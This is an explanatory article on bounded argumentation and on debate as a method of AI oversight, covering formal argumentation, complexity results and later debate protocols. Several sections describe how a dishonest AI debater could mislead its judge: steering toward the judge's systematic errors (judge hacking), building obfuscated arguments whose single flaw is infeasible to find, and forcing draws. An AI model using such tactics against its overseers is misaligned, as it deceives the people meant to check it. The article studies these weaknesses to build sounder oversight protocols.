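# Bounded argumentation: does the side with more resources win, and should known bad actors be ignored?

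## What is bounded argumentation, and what counts as a resource advantage?

Bounded argumentation is argument in which the speakers, the judge or both have limited time, attention or computing power. The judge is whoever decides the dispute, which may be a person, an audience, a court or a program. Nearly all real argument is bounded. Trials have timetables, readers stop reading, and a program that weighs reasons must eventually stop and give an answer. Work on the subject comes from argumentation theory (the study of how people and programs make and answer arguments), complexity theory (the study of how much work a problem needs), economics and epistemology. Much of it concerns how far the outcome of a dispute depends on who is right and how far it depends on who has the resource advantage. A side has a resource advantage if it has more time, money, staff, skill or computing power for making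 and answering arguments.

Suppose a town council has ten minutes to decide whether a bus may use an old bridge. Ana says the bridge can carry the 12-tonne bus. Ben answers that the 1998 inspection report sets a limit of 7.5 tonnes. Ana knows that engineers strengthened the bridge in 2015 and that a new certificate raises the limit to 18 tonnes, but the certificate is in an archive half an hour away and nobody will take her word for it. The ten minutes run out and the chair rules for Ben. Ana's claim was true, and she would have proved it if the council had given her an afternoon.

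Three separate limits affected this exchange. Ana, the speaker, could not produce her best argument in time. Ben, the opponent, could not check whether his objection was out of date; if he had, he would presumably have dropped it. The chair, as judge, could follow and check only a limited amount before the vote. A remedy for one limit may do nothing for another. A longer speaking slot would not have helped Ana, because she was missing a document. And if the certificate had consisted of 400 pages of load calculations, fetching it would hardly have helped the chair, who could not have checked it all before the vote.

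One party can have four kinds of advantage over another. Speed of production is the ability to make arguments faster than the other side can answer them, which speakers exploit in the "Gish gallop", a rapid run of weak arguments. Skill is the ability to make better arguments in the same amount of time. Private information is relevant knowledge that the other side lacks. If Ben had known about the certificate and kept quiet, and Ana had never heard of it, she could not have made up for that by being clever. Endurance is the ability to carry on after the other side has run out of money, staff or patience.

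### Undefeated so far

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher formalized disputes like the one about the bridge in *Dialectics* (1977). *An Executable Specification of a Formal Argumentation Protocol* (Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, 2006) describes his system as a game for three players: a proponent, an opponent and a "determiner", or judge. The proponent has to assert the thesis outright. The opponent only has to say that the contrary holds "for all you have shown", or that it generally holds under some condition and that, for all the proponent has shown, the condition is met. Ben's objection takes the second form. Bridges with a 7.5-tonne limit generally cannot carry 12-tonne buses, and for all Ana has shown, the limit is 7.5 tonnes.

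If a deadline falls before either side gives way, the determiner decides based on how plausible the proponent's unconceded claims are. A party concedes any claim it does not challenge. This rule is harmless when everyone has time to answer everything, but under a deadline, a party with time to answer only four of ten claims concedes the other six.

Artikis and colleagues wanted software agents to play this game, so they had to add time limits for each turn and for the whole argument. Otherwise a program could wait forever for a reply. They also noticed a weakness in an earlier version by the computer scientist Gerhard Brewka, in which an illegal move takes effect unless somebody objects at once. If one participant keeps breaking the rules, the others have to object each time, and the outcome comes to depend on who can keep going longer.

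Ana's claim stands until Ben objects, and would stand again once the certificate defeated his objection. Logicians call such reasoning defeasible, meaning that a conclusion can be reasonable now and lose its support later without anyone having made a mistake. Prakken (1998), in *Formalizing Practical Argumentation, Lecture 2*, distinguishes two ways this happens. A reasoner may get new premises, or may do more computation on the premises it already had. The certificate is a new premise for the council. A chess player who finds the winning move after ten minutes' thought has done more computation on the same position.

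The second way makes every verdict relative to the work done so far. John Pollock, an American philosopher who built one of the first formal systems for defeasible reasoning, accepted this. As Prakken and Horty explain in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, one of his notions of justification depends only on the arguments the reasoner has computed by a given moment. Ideally, justification would depend on all the arguments that anyone could compute, but Pollock recognised that no tractable program can achieve this.

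Loui (1992), in *Process and Policy*, argued that a reasoner with bounded resources, searching one step at a time, does well to follow the rules of a debate. If the search alternates between reasons for and reasons against, neither side will have had the whole budget when it runs out. Loui and Thomas Gordon, another researcher on formal models of argument, also held that resource limits belong in the procedure (who may say what, and when) and that logicians had been wrong to try to build them into the logic. Prakken (1998), in *Formalizing Practical Argumentation, Lecture 6*, reports this view and notes that it leaves open whether to evaluate a dispute on the arguments the parties actually advanced or on all logically possible arguments. Ana loses by the first standard but, granted the certificate, wins by the second.

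Chesñevar and Simari (1996), in *Some theoretical considerations on resource-bounded defeasible argumentation*, concluded that the two standards cannot be kept separate for long. Disputes usually have bounded resources, so an account of what it means for a claim to be "ultimately supported" has to mention the bounds.

The likelihood ratio measures how much a judge should learn from the fact that a claim is undefeated so far. It is the probability that a true claim would survive the challenge divided by the probability that a false one would. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 percent of true claims and 60 percent of false ones survive a ten-minute challenge. The ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, so a judge who began at even odds should move to odds of 3 to 2, a probability of 60 percent. If the challenge lasts a week and only 10 percent of false claims survive it, while 90 percent of true ones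 still do, the ratio is 9 and the same judge should move to 90 percent. If the challenger is so outmatched that 90 percent of false claims survive too, the ratio is 1 and the judge learns nothing from the defender's victory.

### What it costs to find every argument

Most logicians who formalise argument ignore limits on the reasoner's resources. In *Classical Logic, Argument and Dialectic*, D'Agostino and Modgil point out that the standard approaches tacitly assume a reasoner who can construct every argument the premises allow. The reasoner must also check that each argument's premises are consistent and that none of them is superfluous.

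The difference between polynomial and exponential time shows how much that assumes. A task takes polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as n². It takes exponential time if each addition to the problem multiplies the number of steps, as with 2ⁿ. Comparing 20 premises two at a time takes 190 comparisons, while examining every possible combination of them means checking about a million. With 40 premises, the figures are 780 and about 1.1 trillion.

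The benefit of extra resources also depends on how quickly the computation grows as premises are added. With ten times the computing power, the pairwise checker can handle about three times as many premises, but the checker of all combinations can handle only about three more. When the growth is exponential, a party with much more computing power can handle only slightly larger problems than its opponent.

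As far as anyone knows, no polynomial-time method can check in every case whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Van Berkel, D'Agostino and Modgil, in *A dialectical formalisation of preferred subtheories reasoning under resource bounds*, call the standard assumption that reasoners can always do this "logical omniscience". The problem is NP-hard even in propositional logic, which deals only with whole sentences joined by words like "and", "or" and "if". Roughly, a polynomial-time method for it would also solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody has found one. If the logic also includes "all" and "some", no procedure can settle every case, even with unlimited resources.

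A reasoner who stops early can make a more embarrassing mistake than missing a few conclusions. D'Agostino and Modgil show this for ASPIC+, a widely used framework for building and comparing arguments, in *A Fully Rational Account of Structured Argumentation Under Resource Bounds*. In an example of the same form as theirs, somebody accepts that the office was open, that the clerk was there if it was open, and that the clerk was away if it was open. One argument concludes that the clerk was there, and another concludes that the clerk was away.

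In ASPIC+ an argument cannot attack a conclusion that the other side reached by strict deduction, so these two arguments do not attack each other. To show the contradiction, the reasoner has to build further arguments, each using two of the premises to deny the third. A reasoner who runs out of time before building them may accept that the clerk was both there and away.

D'Agostino and Modgil's repair distinguishes the premises that a speaker commits to from those that a speaker merely supposes for the sake of argument. When two arguments reach contradictory conclusions, the reasoner pools their premises, supposes all of them, and derives a contradiction, as people do when they tell someone "you have contradicted yourself". The new argument commits to no premises, so it cannot be defeated. D'Agostino and Modgil prove that a reasoner able to carry out these few steps, which take little computation,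 will never accept two conclusions that contradict each other. The guarantee covers only conclusions that the reasoner has actually drawn, so a contradiction that would take a longer derivation to reveal stays undetected.

The earlier paper also rations derivations, by limiting their depth. Depth is the number of nested levels at which a piece of reasoning splits into cases. "If it rained, the match is off; it rained; so the match is off" has depth zero. Now suppose that either the guard or the cook had the key, that if the guard had it the door was locked, and that if the cook had it the door was locked. Concluding that the door was locked requires considering each case, so the depth is one. For any fixed depth, constructing the arguments is tractable, and each extra level gives a stronger reasoner. "Undefeated so far" can then be made more precise, for example as "undefeated by any argument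 of depth two". So a party limited to depth two will not find a refutation that needs depth three, however fast it works.

### Bounded defensibility

Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, in *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, take up a suggestion by Chesñevar and Simari, that the resources spent on a claim could measure how well justified it is, and turn it into a number. They define a party's power as compute times efficiency, so that working longer and working smarter are interchangeable. The bounded defensibility of a position A, written δ(A), is then:

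δ(A) = the smallest d such that a challenger with power d × p, holding some rival position B, reliably defeats a defender of A with power p.

The challenger may pick any B, including the one that is easiest to defend. "Reliably" means that the challenger's scores over many separate debates are statistically significantly higher, for instance at the usual 5 percent threshold.

If δ(A) = 10, a defender with one day to prepare loses only to a challenger with ten days, or with two days and five times the efficiency. If δ(A) = 0.1, a defender with ten days loses to an equally skilled challenger with one. Suppose an honest side defends a true position with a value of 10. It holds out against an opponent five times as powerful but loses to one twenty times as powerful (assuming, as seems reasonable, that extra power never hurts a challenger). A dishonest side defending a false position with a value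 of 0.1 loses an even match, and needs more than ten times its challenger's power to hold out. In this example, being right gives the honest side an advantage, but an opponent with enough resources can overcome it. The definition doesn't guarantee that true positions have high values, so that would have to be checked case by case.

Bricman and colleagues also assume that only the ratio of the two sides' power matters, so multiplying both by the same factor doesn't change the result. This looks wrong for any refutation that takes a fixed minimum amount of work. Suppose a company claims that its accounts contain no errors, but they contain one that takes 100 hours to find, and the company has no answer once somebody points it out. If power is measured in hours of work at equal skill, a critic with twice the company's power fails when the critic has 20 hours and the company has 10, but wins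 when they have 200 and 100.

In this example the challenger needs 100/p times the defender's power, which is 10 when the company has 10 hours and 0.1 when it has 1,000. The same claim therefore gets both of the values worked through above. The published formula makes this worse by taking the smallest d over every possible p. For the company's accounts that number approaches zero, which would indicate an extremely vulnerable position, even though a critic with 20 hours cannot successfully challenge them. It would be safer to state defensibility at a given level of power. An obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate, is the case where the minimum effort needed exceeds what either debater has available.

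Defenders, too, need a fixed amount of time or other resources to make some arguments. Ana needed an hour to fetch her certificate and come back, so extending the meeting from ten minutes to twenty would not have changed the result, but extending it to two hours would have reversed it.

The product of compute and efficiency also doesn't obviously account for private information. Speed and endurance can count as compute, and skill as efficiency, but a document that only one side holds is neither. Bricman and colleagues acknowledge that the product may oversimplify, and they call the formalism a rudimentary sketch. Their experiments are weaker still. They trained a language model, DebateGPT, to argue, and scored its debates with their own algorithm, ArgRank. Bricman later described the preliminary results as poor and planned to replace ArgRank with more traditional methods.

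ArgRank determines which party wins, so replacing it would change δ(A). It adapts PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links between them, to a graph of which statements support or attack which others. A party "wins" when its statements get the higher rating. In a debate, for example, a false position may be very hard to defeat if its defender talks fast and the chair counts unanswered points, but the same position may be defeated within minutes if the chair picks one point and checks it.

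## Which claims can a judge with little time test?

Some claims come with a short proof. Suppose Ana tells the council that some selection from its 40 unpaid invoices adds up to exactly £10,000. Finding such a selection may take her all night, since there are over a trillion possibilities, but once she hands over a list of seven invoices, the chair can add them up in a minute. Complexity theorists call this class of questions NP. It contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a judge can check in polynomial time.

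Ben's claim that no selection comes to £10,000 is harder to test. It may have no short proof, and the chair can't try every selection. But the chair can ask Ana for a counterexample. If Ana wants to win, and would find such a selection if there were one, her failure to produce it is strong evidence that Ben is right. So an opponent who is good at searching can make a claim testable even when its advocate can't prove it.

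### Halving the disagreement

Suppose the council made 1,024 payments last year. Ana says they total £600,000 and Ben says £590,000. The chair doesn't have time to add them up, and checking only a few would not prove either total.

The chair asks Ana for two subtotals, one for payments 1 to 512 and one for payments 513 to 1,024, and checks that they add up to £600,000. If the true total is £590,000, at least one subtotal must be wrong. Ben says which, and Ana has to split that half in the same way. After ten splits, only payment 307 is left, and Ana has committed herself to £12,000 for it. The chair checks the receipt, which shows £2,000, and rules for Ben.

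The chair did ten additions and read one receipt, where a full check would have taken 1,023 additions and 1,024 receipts. For about a million payments, ten more splits would be enough. If Ana's figures are right at every split, Ben can only lead the chair to a receipt that confirms them. But if her total is correct and she puts £10,000 too much in one half and £10,000 too little in the other, Ben can win even though her claim is true.

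Cryptographers use competing parties in much the same way. In the refereed delegation of Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013), a weak computer gives a calculation to two stronger ones and referees between them if their answers differ. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as a relative of AI debate.

Halving reduces the work of refuting the claim for the chair but not for Ben, who must already have done the sum himself to know which half is wrong. If a single payment is wrong and Ben guesses at every split, his chance of finding it is 1 in 1,024, no better than if he picked a receipt at random.

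### One path through the tree

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, as a way to train systems whose answers people cannot check directly. They proved that if both debaters play as well as possible, a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE, whereas a judge who hears a single advocate can settle only questions in NP. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and, nearly all complexity theorists believe, much more.

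The difference is easier to see in a game tree. Each point in the tree is a stage of the debate, each branch is something the next speaker could say, and each end is a finished debate that the judge marks as a win for Ana or for Ben. With a single advocate, the tree has one layer of branches, and Ana picks one. The answer is yes if at least one branch ends in a win for her, as in the invoice problem.

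When the speakers alternate, a point where Ana speaks is good for her if at least one branch from it is good for her, and a point where Ben speaks is good for her only if every branch is. Anyone with enough time can work back from the ends to the start. With 20 statements and two options for each, there are 1,048,576 ends, but a computer that checks them in turn needs to store little more than its current path. Such games therefore belong to PSPACE, which allows plenty of time but limited memory.

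The judge has to look only at the end the game reaches and the path to it. If the top of the tree is good for Ana, she has a move that keeps her position good, and nothing Ben says next can change that. Strong play therefore leads to an end marked for Ana. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play one game of Go, who can't evaluate the moves but can count the score. The proof of the theorem is short because a textbook result already turns every PSPACE question into a game of this kind. Li and colleagues trace the underlying idea to work on alternating Turing machines by Chandra and others in 1981.

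Irving and colleagues also apply the halving method to prime numbers. There are about 10³⁰ whole numbers below 2¹⁰⁰. If Ana says how many are prime, Ben can narrow the dispute to one number in 100 halvings, and the judge then tests whether that number is prime. But the debaters need to know the count to play honestly, and the best method Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, or about a quadrillion.

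Silence counts as concession in Rescher's system, but the 2018 design follows only one path, so a debater can win by refuting one of the opponent's claims and ignoring the rest. A faster speaker gains nothing by adding weak claims, since each gives the other side another claim to refute. Irving and colleagues concede that judges may find this unnatural, and may keep believing a moving argument after the speaker's other argument has turned out to be misleading.

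The proof of the theorem depends on debaters having unlimited computing power. Choosing the right branch requires knowing which parts of the tree favor which debater, and working that out can take exponential time. If one debater can do it and the other can't, the path the judge sees depends on who is the better player as well as on who is right. Irving and colleagues accept that a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that its opponent cannot refute, and they describe their complexity results as only analogies. Later protocols for debaters with limited computing power have to restrict the kinds of argument a debater may use.

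### A judge who can check one fact

Often the speaker has no informed opponent. Glazer and Rubinstein studied this case in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), where a judge hears one speaker who has a stake in the decision, needs to know two facts and has time to check only one. In one of their examples, a job applicant describes two previous jobs and the employer can interview only one of the former bosses.

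Suppose the applicant's scores in the two jobs are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The employer should hire if the scores add up to at least 1. The applicant knows both scores and wants to be hired whatever they are. If the employer ignores what the applicant says, the best rule is to check one job and hire if its score is at least 1/2. This rule gives the wrong decision a quarter of the time.

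The employer does better by letting the applicant choose which score to show, and hiring if it reaches some threshold t (of at least 1/2). Picture every possible pair of scores as a point in a square with sides of length 1. The employer hires wrongly if one score reaches t but the two add up to less than 1. Those points form two triangles, one for each job, with two sides of length 1 − t, and their total area is (1 − t)². The employer rejects wrongly if both scores fall short of t but add up to at least 1. Those points form a triangle with two sides of length 2t − 1 and an area of (2t − 1)²/2. The probability of error is therefore:

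E(t) = (1 − t)² + (2t − 1)²/2

The slope of this curve is 6t − 4, which is zero at t = 2/3. The error there is 1/9 + 1/18, or 1/6.

No rule can do better than this, even one that uses chance. Consider an applicant with scores of 0.6 and 0.6, who deserves the job, and two who don't, with 0.6 and 0.2 and with 0.2 and 0.6. If the employer hires the deserving applicant after checking one score, one of the other two could also get hired by making the same claims, because that applicant also has 0.6 on the score the employer checks. So under any rule, the probabilities of error for these three applicants add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein fit enough separate trios of this kind into the square to prove that 1/6 is the minimum.

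The claims a judge can test also depend on what the speaker is trying to prove. Suppose two witnesses each gave one of ten possible answers, with all 100 pairs equally likely, and the judge can question only one witness. A lawyer says that their answers differ. The judge can make the lawyer state both answers and then question one witness at random. If the answers differ, the lawyer tells the truth and passes. If they match, as they do in 10 of the 100 pairs, the lawyer has to misstate one and gets caught half the time, so the judge is wrong in 5 percent of all cases.

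If the lawyer instead claims that the answers match, the same method works badly, because the claim is false for 90 of the pairs and the judge would accept half of those lies. The judge would do better to reject the claim without hearing the argument, which is wrong in only 10 percent of cases. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule does better.

An informed opponent would solve both problems. The lawyer states both answers, the opponent says which one is false, and the judge checks that one. The same procedure would reduce the employer's error from 1/6 to zero. It is in effect the halving method with a single split.

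The earlier *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) models a judge who faces two informed speakers but has time for only two arguments. Each of five facts favours one speaker or the other, and the judge wants to side with the speaker favoured by the majority. The speakers can withhold facts but cannot lie. If one speaker presents both arguments and wins with any two favourable facts, the judge decides wrongly in 10 of the 32 possible situations. The best rule for a single speaker reduces this to 4. If each speaker makes one argument, the best rule leaves 5 errors when they speak at the same time and 3 when one answers the other.

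How much a counterargument should count depends on what it answers, because the judge also learns from what the speaker could have said and didn't. Under the rule that achieves 3, if the first speaker cites fact 1, the second wins only by citing fact 2. Fact 3 is worth exactly as much, but a speaker who answers with it reveals that fact 2 was not available, so the judge learns three facts from two arguments. Likewise, if the first speaker opens with fact 3, answering with fact 1 is not enough.

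People seem to have some intuition for this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students how to answer a report that one television channel had the better programmes on Tuesday. The students could reply with a report favouring the other channel on either Wednesday or Thursday, and about 69 percent chose Wednesday, although no day mattered more than another. This small survey covered only the choice of reply and did not test whether judges reach better verdicts.

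The three remaining errors come from the limit of one favourable fact per speaker. Suppose the first speaker could name three facts as favourable without showing evidence, and the second could then disprove one of those claims. A first speaker with a majority of favourable facts could name three that were favourable and win, while one without a majority would have to include a fact that was not and lose. If the second speaker knew which fact to pick, the judge would never be wrong and would still see evidence about only one fact.

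### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little a judge needs to read. Their measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) the judge must read, counting both the question and the record of the debate, to be sure of the right verdict when the honest side argues as well as possible.

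A method called cross-examination keeps the number of bits the judge reads low. Ana writes out every step of a calculation, where each step combines two bits into one. Ben either accepts the calculation or gives the number of one step he says is faulty. The judge reads Ben's number, Ana's result for that step and the two bits that went into it. For a calculation of 1,024 steps, Ben's number takes ten bits, so the judge reads a total of 13 bits. For s steps, the total is log₂(s) + 3.

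Ana can write out the judge's own checking procedure in the same way, and Ben can look for a faulty step in it. So if a polynomial-time judge can settle a question of length n by debate, a judge who reads only some fixed multiple of log n bits can too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove the converse, provided the polynomial-time judge may use a crib sheet of polynomial length that depends only on n.

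Each bit the judge reads can lead to one of two places to look next, so the paths a judge could follow in ten readings include at most 1,023 places. If the answer might depend on any one of a million bits, the judge needs about 20 readings. Randomly choosing where to look saves at most about three readings, even if the judge may be wrong a third of the time.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that around 20 readings are enough for a million bits, however complex the problem. That number is the minimum. By their formula, the method takes about 43 readings if the judge's checking procedure has a trillion steps. This is still very little work for the judge, but Ana has to write out a trillion steps and Ben has to find the bad one. The theorem again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge's work stays this small without that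 assumption.

### When the judge gets it wrong

A verdict that depends on 13 bits is wrong if the judge misreads the one that matters. Irving and colleagues based their hopes for debate on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, and they said that only experiments could establish this for human judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a debater may find the exact flaw and still lose.

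Whether the errors follow a pattern matters more than how common they are. Suppose the chair reads 99 percent of the council's 1,024 receipts correctly but always accepts the stated amount on the other ten or so because they are in a foreign currency. If Ana puts her false £10,000 into one of those, the chair will rule for her every time, even if Ben leads the chair to the right receipt. The chair's high average accuracy doesn't prevent this, because Ana chooses where to put the error.

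Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) develop this argument in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), they show that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. Voudouris and colleagues also argue that a judge has to be reliable on the worst claim a debater could steer towards, because good performance on typical claims doesn't protect against a debater who picks the claim.

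Their suggested remedy is a jury of judges who differ from one another. If three judges each misread a receipt 10 percent of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. But if all three make the same mistakes with foreign currencies, voting doesn't correct them. Carro and colleagues saw this with panels of copies of one AI model. When most of the copies started with the same false belief, majority voting preserved the error, and a larger panel didn't help.

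An early sign of the problem appeared in the 2018 paper, in which Irving and colleagues had two programs argue about which handwritten digit an image showed. A third program judged the debate, seeing only the six pixels that the debaters revealed. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent, but most of the lies that succeeded were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only lit pixels, so an honest debater could not refute such a lie by pointing to a dark spot where an 8 would have been lit. In a follow-up, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, the opponent seemed to help mainly by making the judge's quirks harder to exploit, and not through the mechanism in the theorem.

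### Claims that stay out of reach

The dispute over the accounts ended with a receipt that neither side could fake. Without the receipts, Ana and Ben could still have narrowed their disagreement to payment 307, but the chair would have had no reason to believe either of them. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that nobody ever uncovers. Ana's bridge certificate was likewise unseen while it sat in the archive. Neither more time for argument nor a better opponent helps with such claims unless somebody can produce the evidence.

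Claims about random processes are hard to test for another reason. Suppose Ana reports a simulation of 100 days, each with an even chance of rain, in which it rained every day. The chance of that is about 1 in 10³⁰. Ben can halve the period until one day is left, but rain on one day is plausible, so the judge finds nothing wrong. Ben could win here by pointing to the number of rainy days, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such a giveaway always exists. Fixing the random numbers in advance would let the judge check any step, but the debaters would then have to work out what those exact numbers lead to. That is probably beyond any realistic system if the process is chaotic.

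Other disputes are too long. If a debate stops after 100 statements and the losing side can delay defeat until the 101st, the judge never sees it lose. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who shows that a question cannot be settled in the time available. Ana could make this claim and then stall, while Ben tries to force a result within the limit. If Ben fails, she has made her case. Judges have to be strict about such claims, because debate is useless if debaters can always get away with pleading ignorance.

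A judge can test some claims without understanding the subject. Someone who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that if all functors of a certain type are unique, and this functor is of that type, then it is unique. This works as long as the argument follows explicit rules. But experts also rely on judgments that nobody has managed to turn into rules, and when an argument depends on such judgments, the debaters have no simple last step to show the judge.

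Combining many pieces of weak evidence raises a similar difficulty. If the pieces simply add up, the judge can treat them like the council's payments. But a historian may call a letter a forgery because of thirty small oddities, some of which matter only in combination. Ben can correctly say that any one of them proves little. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the speaker has overstated it. They add that this needs testing, since people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

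## Can a false argument be cheap to make and too costly to refute?

Ben could find the false payment in the council's accounts because he could add up the receipts himself. In some disputes neither side has such a check, so both may know that a long argument contains a mistake without being able to say where it is.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that people can build such arguments on purpose. They tested Irving and colleagues' debate design on physics problems, with human debaters and with judges who reasoned well but got some easier physics questions wrong. Dishonest debaters found one trick after another, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. When debaters dodged questions, the researchers required them to state separate claims that the opponent could attack. When debaters used a vague word and later chose whichever meaning suited them, the researchers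 let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen only the start of the debate.

Barnes and Christiano found no rule change that stopped debaters from making arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. As far as they could tell, a debater could do this for every physics question they were studying. They gave examples but no win rates, and they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the errors.

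### One false step among a thousand

The trick is easiest to see in formal logic. Suppose Ana has to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false. Then she makes two claims: that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F.

In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Ben knows that F is false. So if A is true, Ana's second claim is false, and if A is false, her first claim is false. Ben therefore knows that exactly one of the claims is wrong, but he has to guess which because he doesn't know whether A is true.

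When Ben challenges a claim, call it P, Ana defends it in a similar way. She picks another even-odds statement B and claims both "if B, then P" and "if that first claim is true, then P". If P is true, both claims are true. If P is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B, so Ben has to guess again.

After ten rounds, the debate could have ended on any of 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. Ana has had to state only 20 claims, two in each round. If Ben guesses every time, his chance of reaching the false one is 1 in 1,024, as it was with the payments. After 20 rounds, Ana has stated 40 claims and his chance is about one in a million. Questioning her doesn't help him, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

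A judge who checks the last claim learns almost nothing, because a sound argument always passes this check and Ana's ten-round argument passes it 1,023 times out of 1,024. The likelihood ratio is about 1.001. To have a 95 percent chance of finding the flaw, the judge would have to check 973 of the 1,024 claims at random.

In the physics debates, the dishonest side looked for subclaims that an honest debater might plausibly make. Each subclaim was probably true if the debater's answer was right, and about 50 percent likely to be true if the answer was wrong. A debater who keeps doing this ends up either defending something true or collecting false assumptions that make a false answer easy to derive.

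Factoring provides an example. Ana claims that a number is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The number is actually the product of two very large primes, and a quick test can show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. Ben therefore knows that one of Ana's two claims about factors is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could find the factors, and much of modern encryption relies on nobody being able to do that. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could see through this particular argument, because factoring is known to be hard and Ben's failure to find a factor is therefore no sign that there isn't one. They found no similar warning sign in the physics arguments.

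A judge who distrusts every long argument that one mistake would ruin may also distrust honest ones. Barnes and Christiano had written out less than half of one honest physics argument when it already had about 30 parts. The biggest disagreement over a final claim was between roughly 100 percent and 96 percent, so a judge would often have to be at least 99 percent sure to side with the right debater. An expert may sense that an argument approaches the problem in a suspiciously messy way, but may be unable to pass on that sense if it comes from having solved hundreds of problems. A dishonest debater can also call an honest argument suspiciously messy.

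Under the older rules, a debater who couldn't point to a flaw lost. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) point out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that this lets a dishonest debater force a draw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only when a random search would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. This can hold because the argument is short enough for the debaters to search, or because it stays correct unless it contains many flaws. Later protocols rely on one of these properties.

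### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) applies the cross-examination method described earlier to arguments that Ana writes out in full, in steps small enough for a person to check. Its main addition is a limit on how much work the honest side needs to do. If the argument has T steps, an honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

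The proof is simple. The agreed procedure determines each step from the ones before it, so Ben can redo the steps in order until one doesn't match Ana's. Even if Ana is more powerful, she can't hide a mistake from him, because she has expanded every step. If Ana is honest, the judge finds nothing wrong with any step Ben names, however clever he is.

Judgments vary from person to person, so the protocol also has a version for uncertain steps. In one example, Ana reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study she thinks has a clear methodological flaw. She has to say what share of people would agree, perhaps three quarters. If Ben disputes her figure, the judge asks a number of people and rules for Ana if the share who agree is close enough to it.

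This version also prevents Ana from making it rain on all 100 days of her simulation. At each step she states the probability, each debater supplies a random number, and the two numbers together determine the result. Neither debater can steer the outcome if the other's number is really random.

Small errors in many probabilities could still add up. The guarantee therefore depends on a number K, defined so that if no judgment's probability is off by more than one percentage point, the final probability is off by at most K points. The number of human answers the judge needs grows with K² and doesn't depend on the length of the argument. But with K = 1, the formula in the published proof requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question. Constants in proofs like this are usually much larger than necessary, so a practical version might need far fewer.

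The bigger limitation is that somebody has to write the argument out. A programmer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an AI system may have a short argument that it can follow, while the version that people can check is too long for it to produce. The theorem also doesn't count the work of finding a solution, which Ana sometimes has to do as well as defend it.

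### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, June 2025) describes a protocol that lets Ana expand only part of her argument. Ben estimates how likely each of her claims is to be true, and she has to show that his estimates are wrong. He no longer has to find the flaw. If neither can locate one, Ben wins.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules. Ana answers the question and Ben estimates how likely a "yes" is. She splits her answer into a few subclaims, and he estimates the probability of every combination of them being true or false. Ana picks one subclaim, says whether Ben's estimate for it is too high or too low, and splits it further. Ben's estimates for the new parts may imply a different probability for the subclaim than he gave before. Ana gains the difference if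 she predicted its direction correctly and loses the same amount if she didn't. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Ben's estimate.

Suppose Ana splits a false claim into ten subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold, and neither debater can tell which one is false. Ben says that exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be false, so each has a 90 percent chance of being true. If human judgment is the next step, Ana can pick a subclaim at random and say that 90 percent is too low. Nine times out of ten she gains 0.1, and one time out of ten she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing.

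Ben avoids contradicting himself by estimating the subclaims jointly. If he instead rated each of the ten 90 percent likely and treated them as independent, he would imply a 35 percent chance that all were true. That would contradict his view that Ana's original claim was false, and she could collect for pointing it out.

Now suppose that Ana is honest and all ten subclaims are true, but Ben makes the same estimates. He is completely wrong about her original claim but wrong by only 10 points about each part. Ana can gain only 0.1 by challenging any one of them. A dishonest Ben could use this to defeat many correct arguments.

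The protocol therefore protects an honest Ana only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the chance of error on each subclaim is at most ε, the chance of error on the conclusion is at most ρ × ε, however the errors are correlated. For ten subclaims that all have to be true, ρ is 10. The rules multiply the stakes by ρ after each round. In the proof, Ben gains no more from misleading estimates in one round than he loses because of them in the next. Over all the rounds, they leave him with a net loss, so he does best to be honest.

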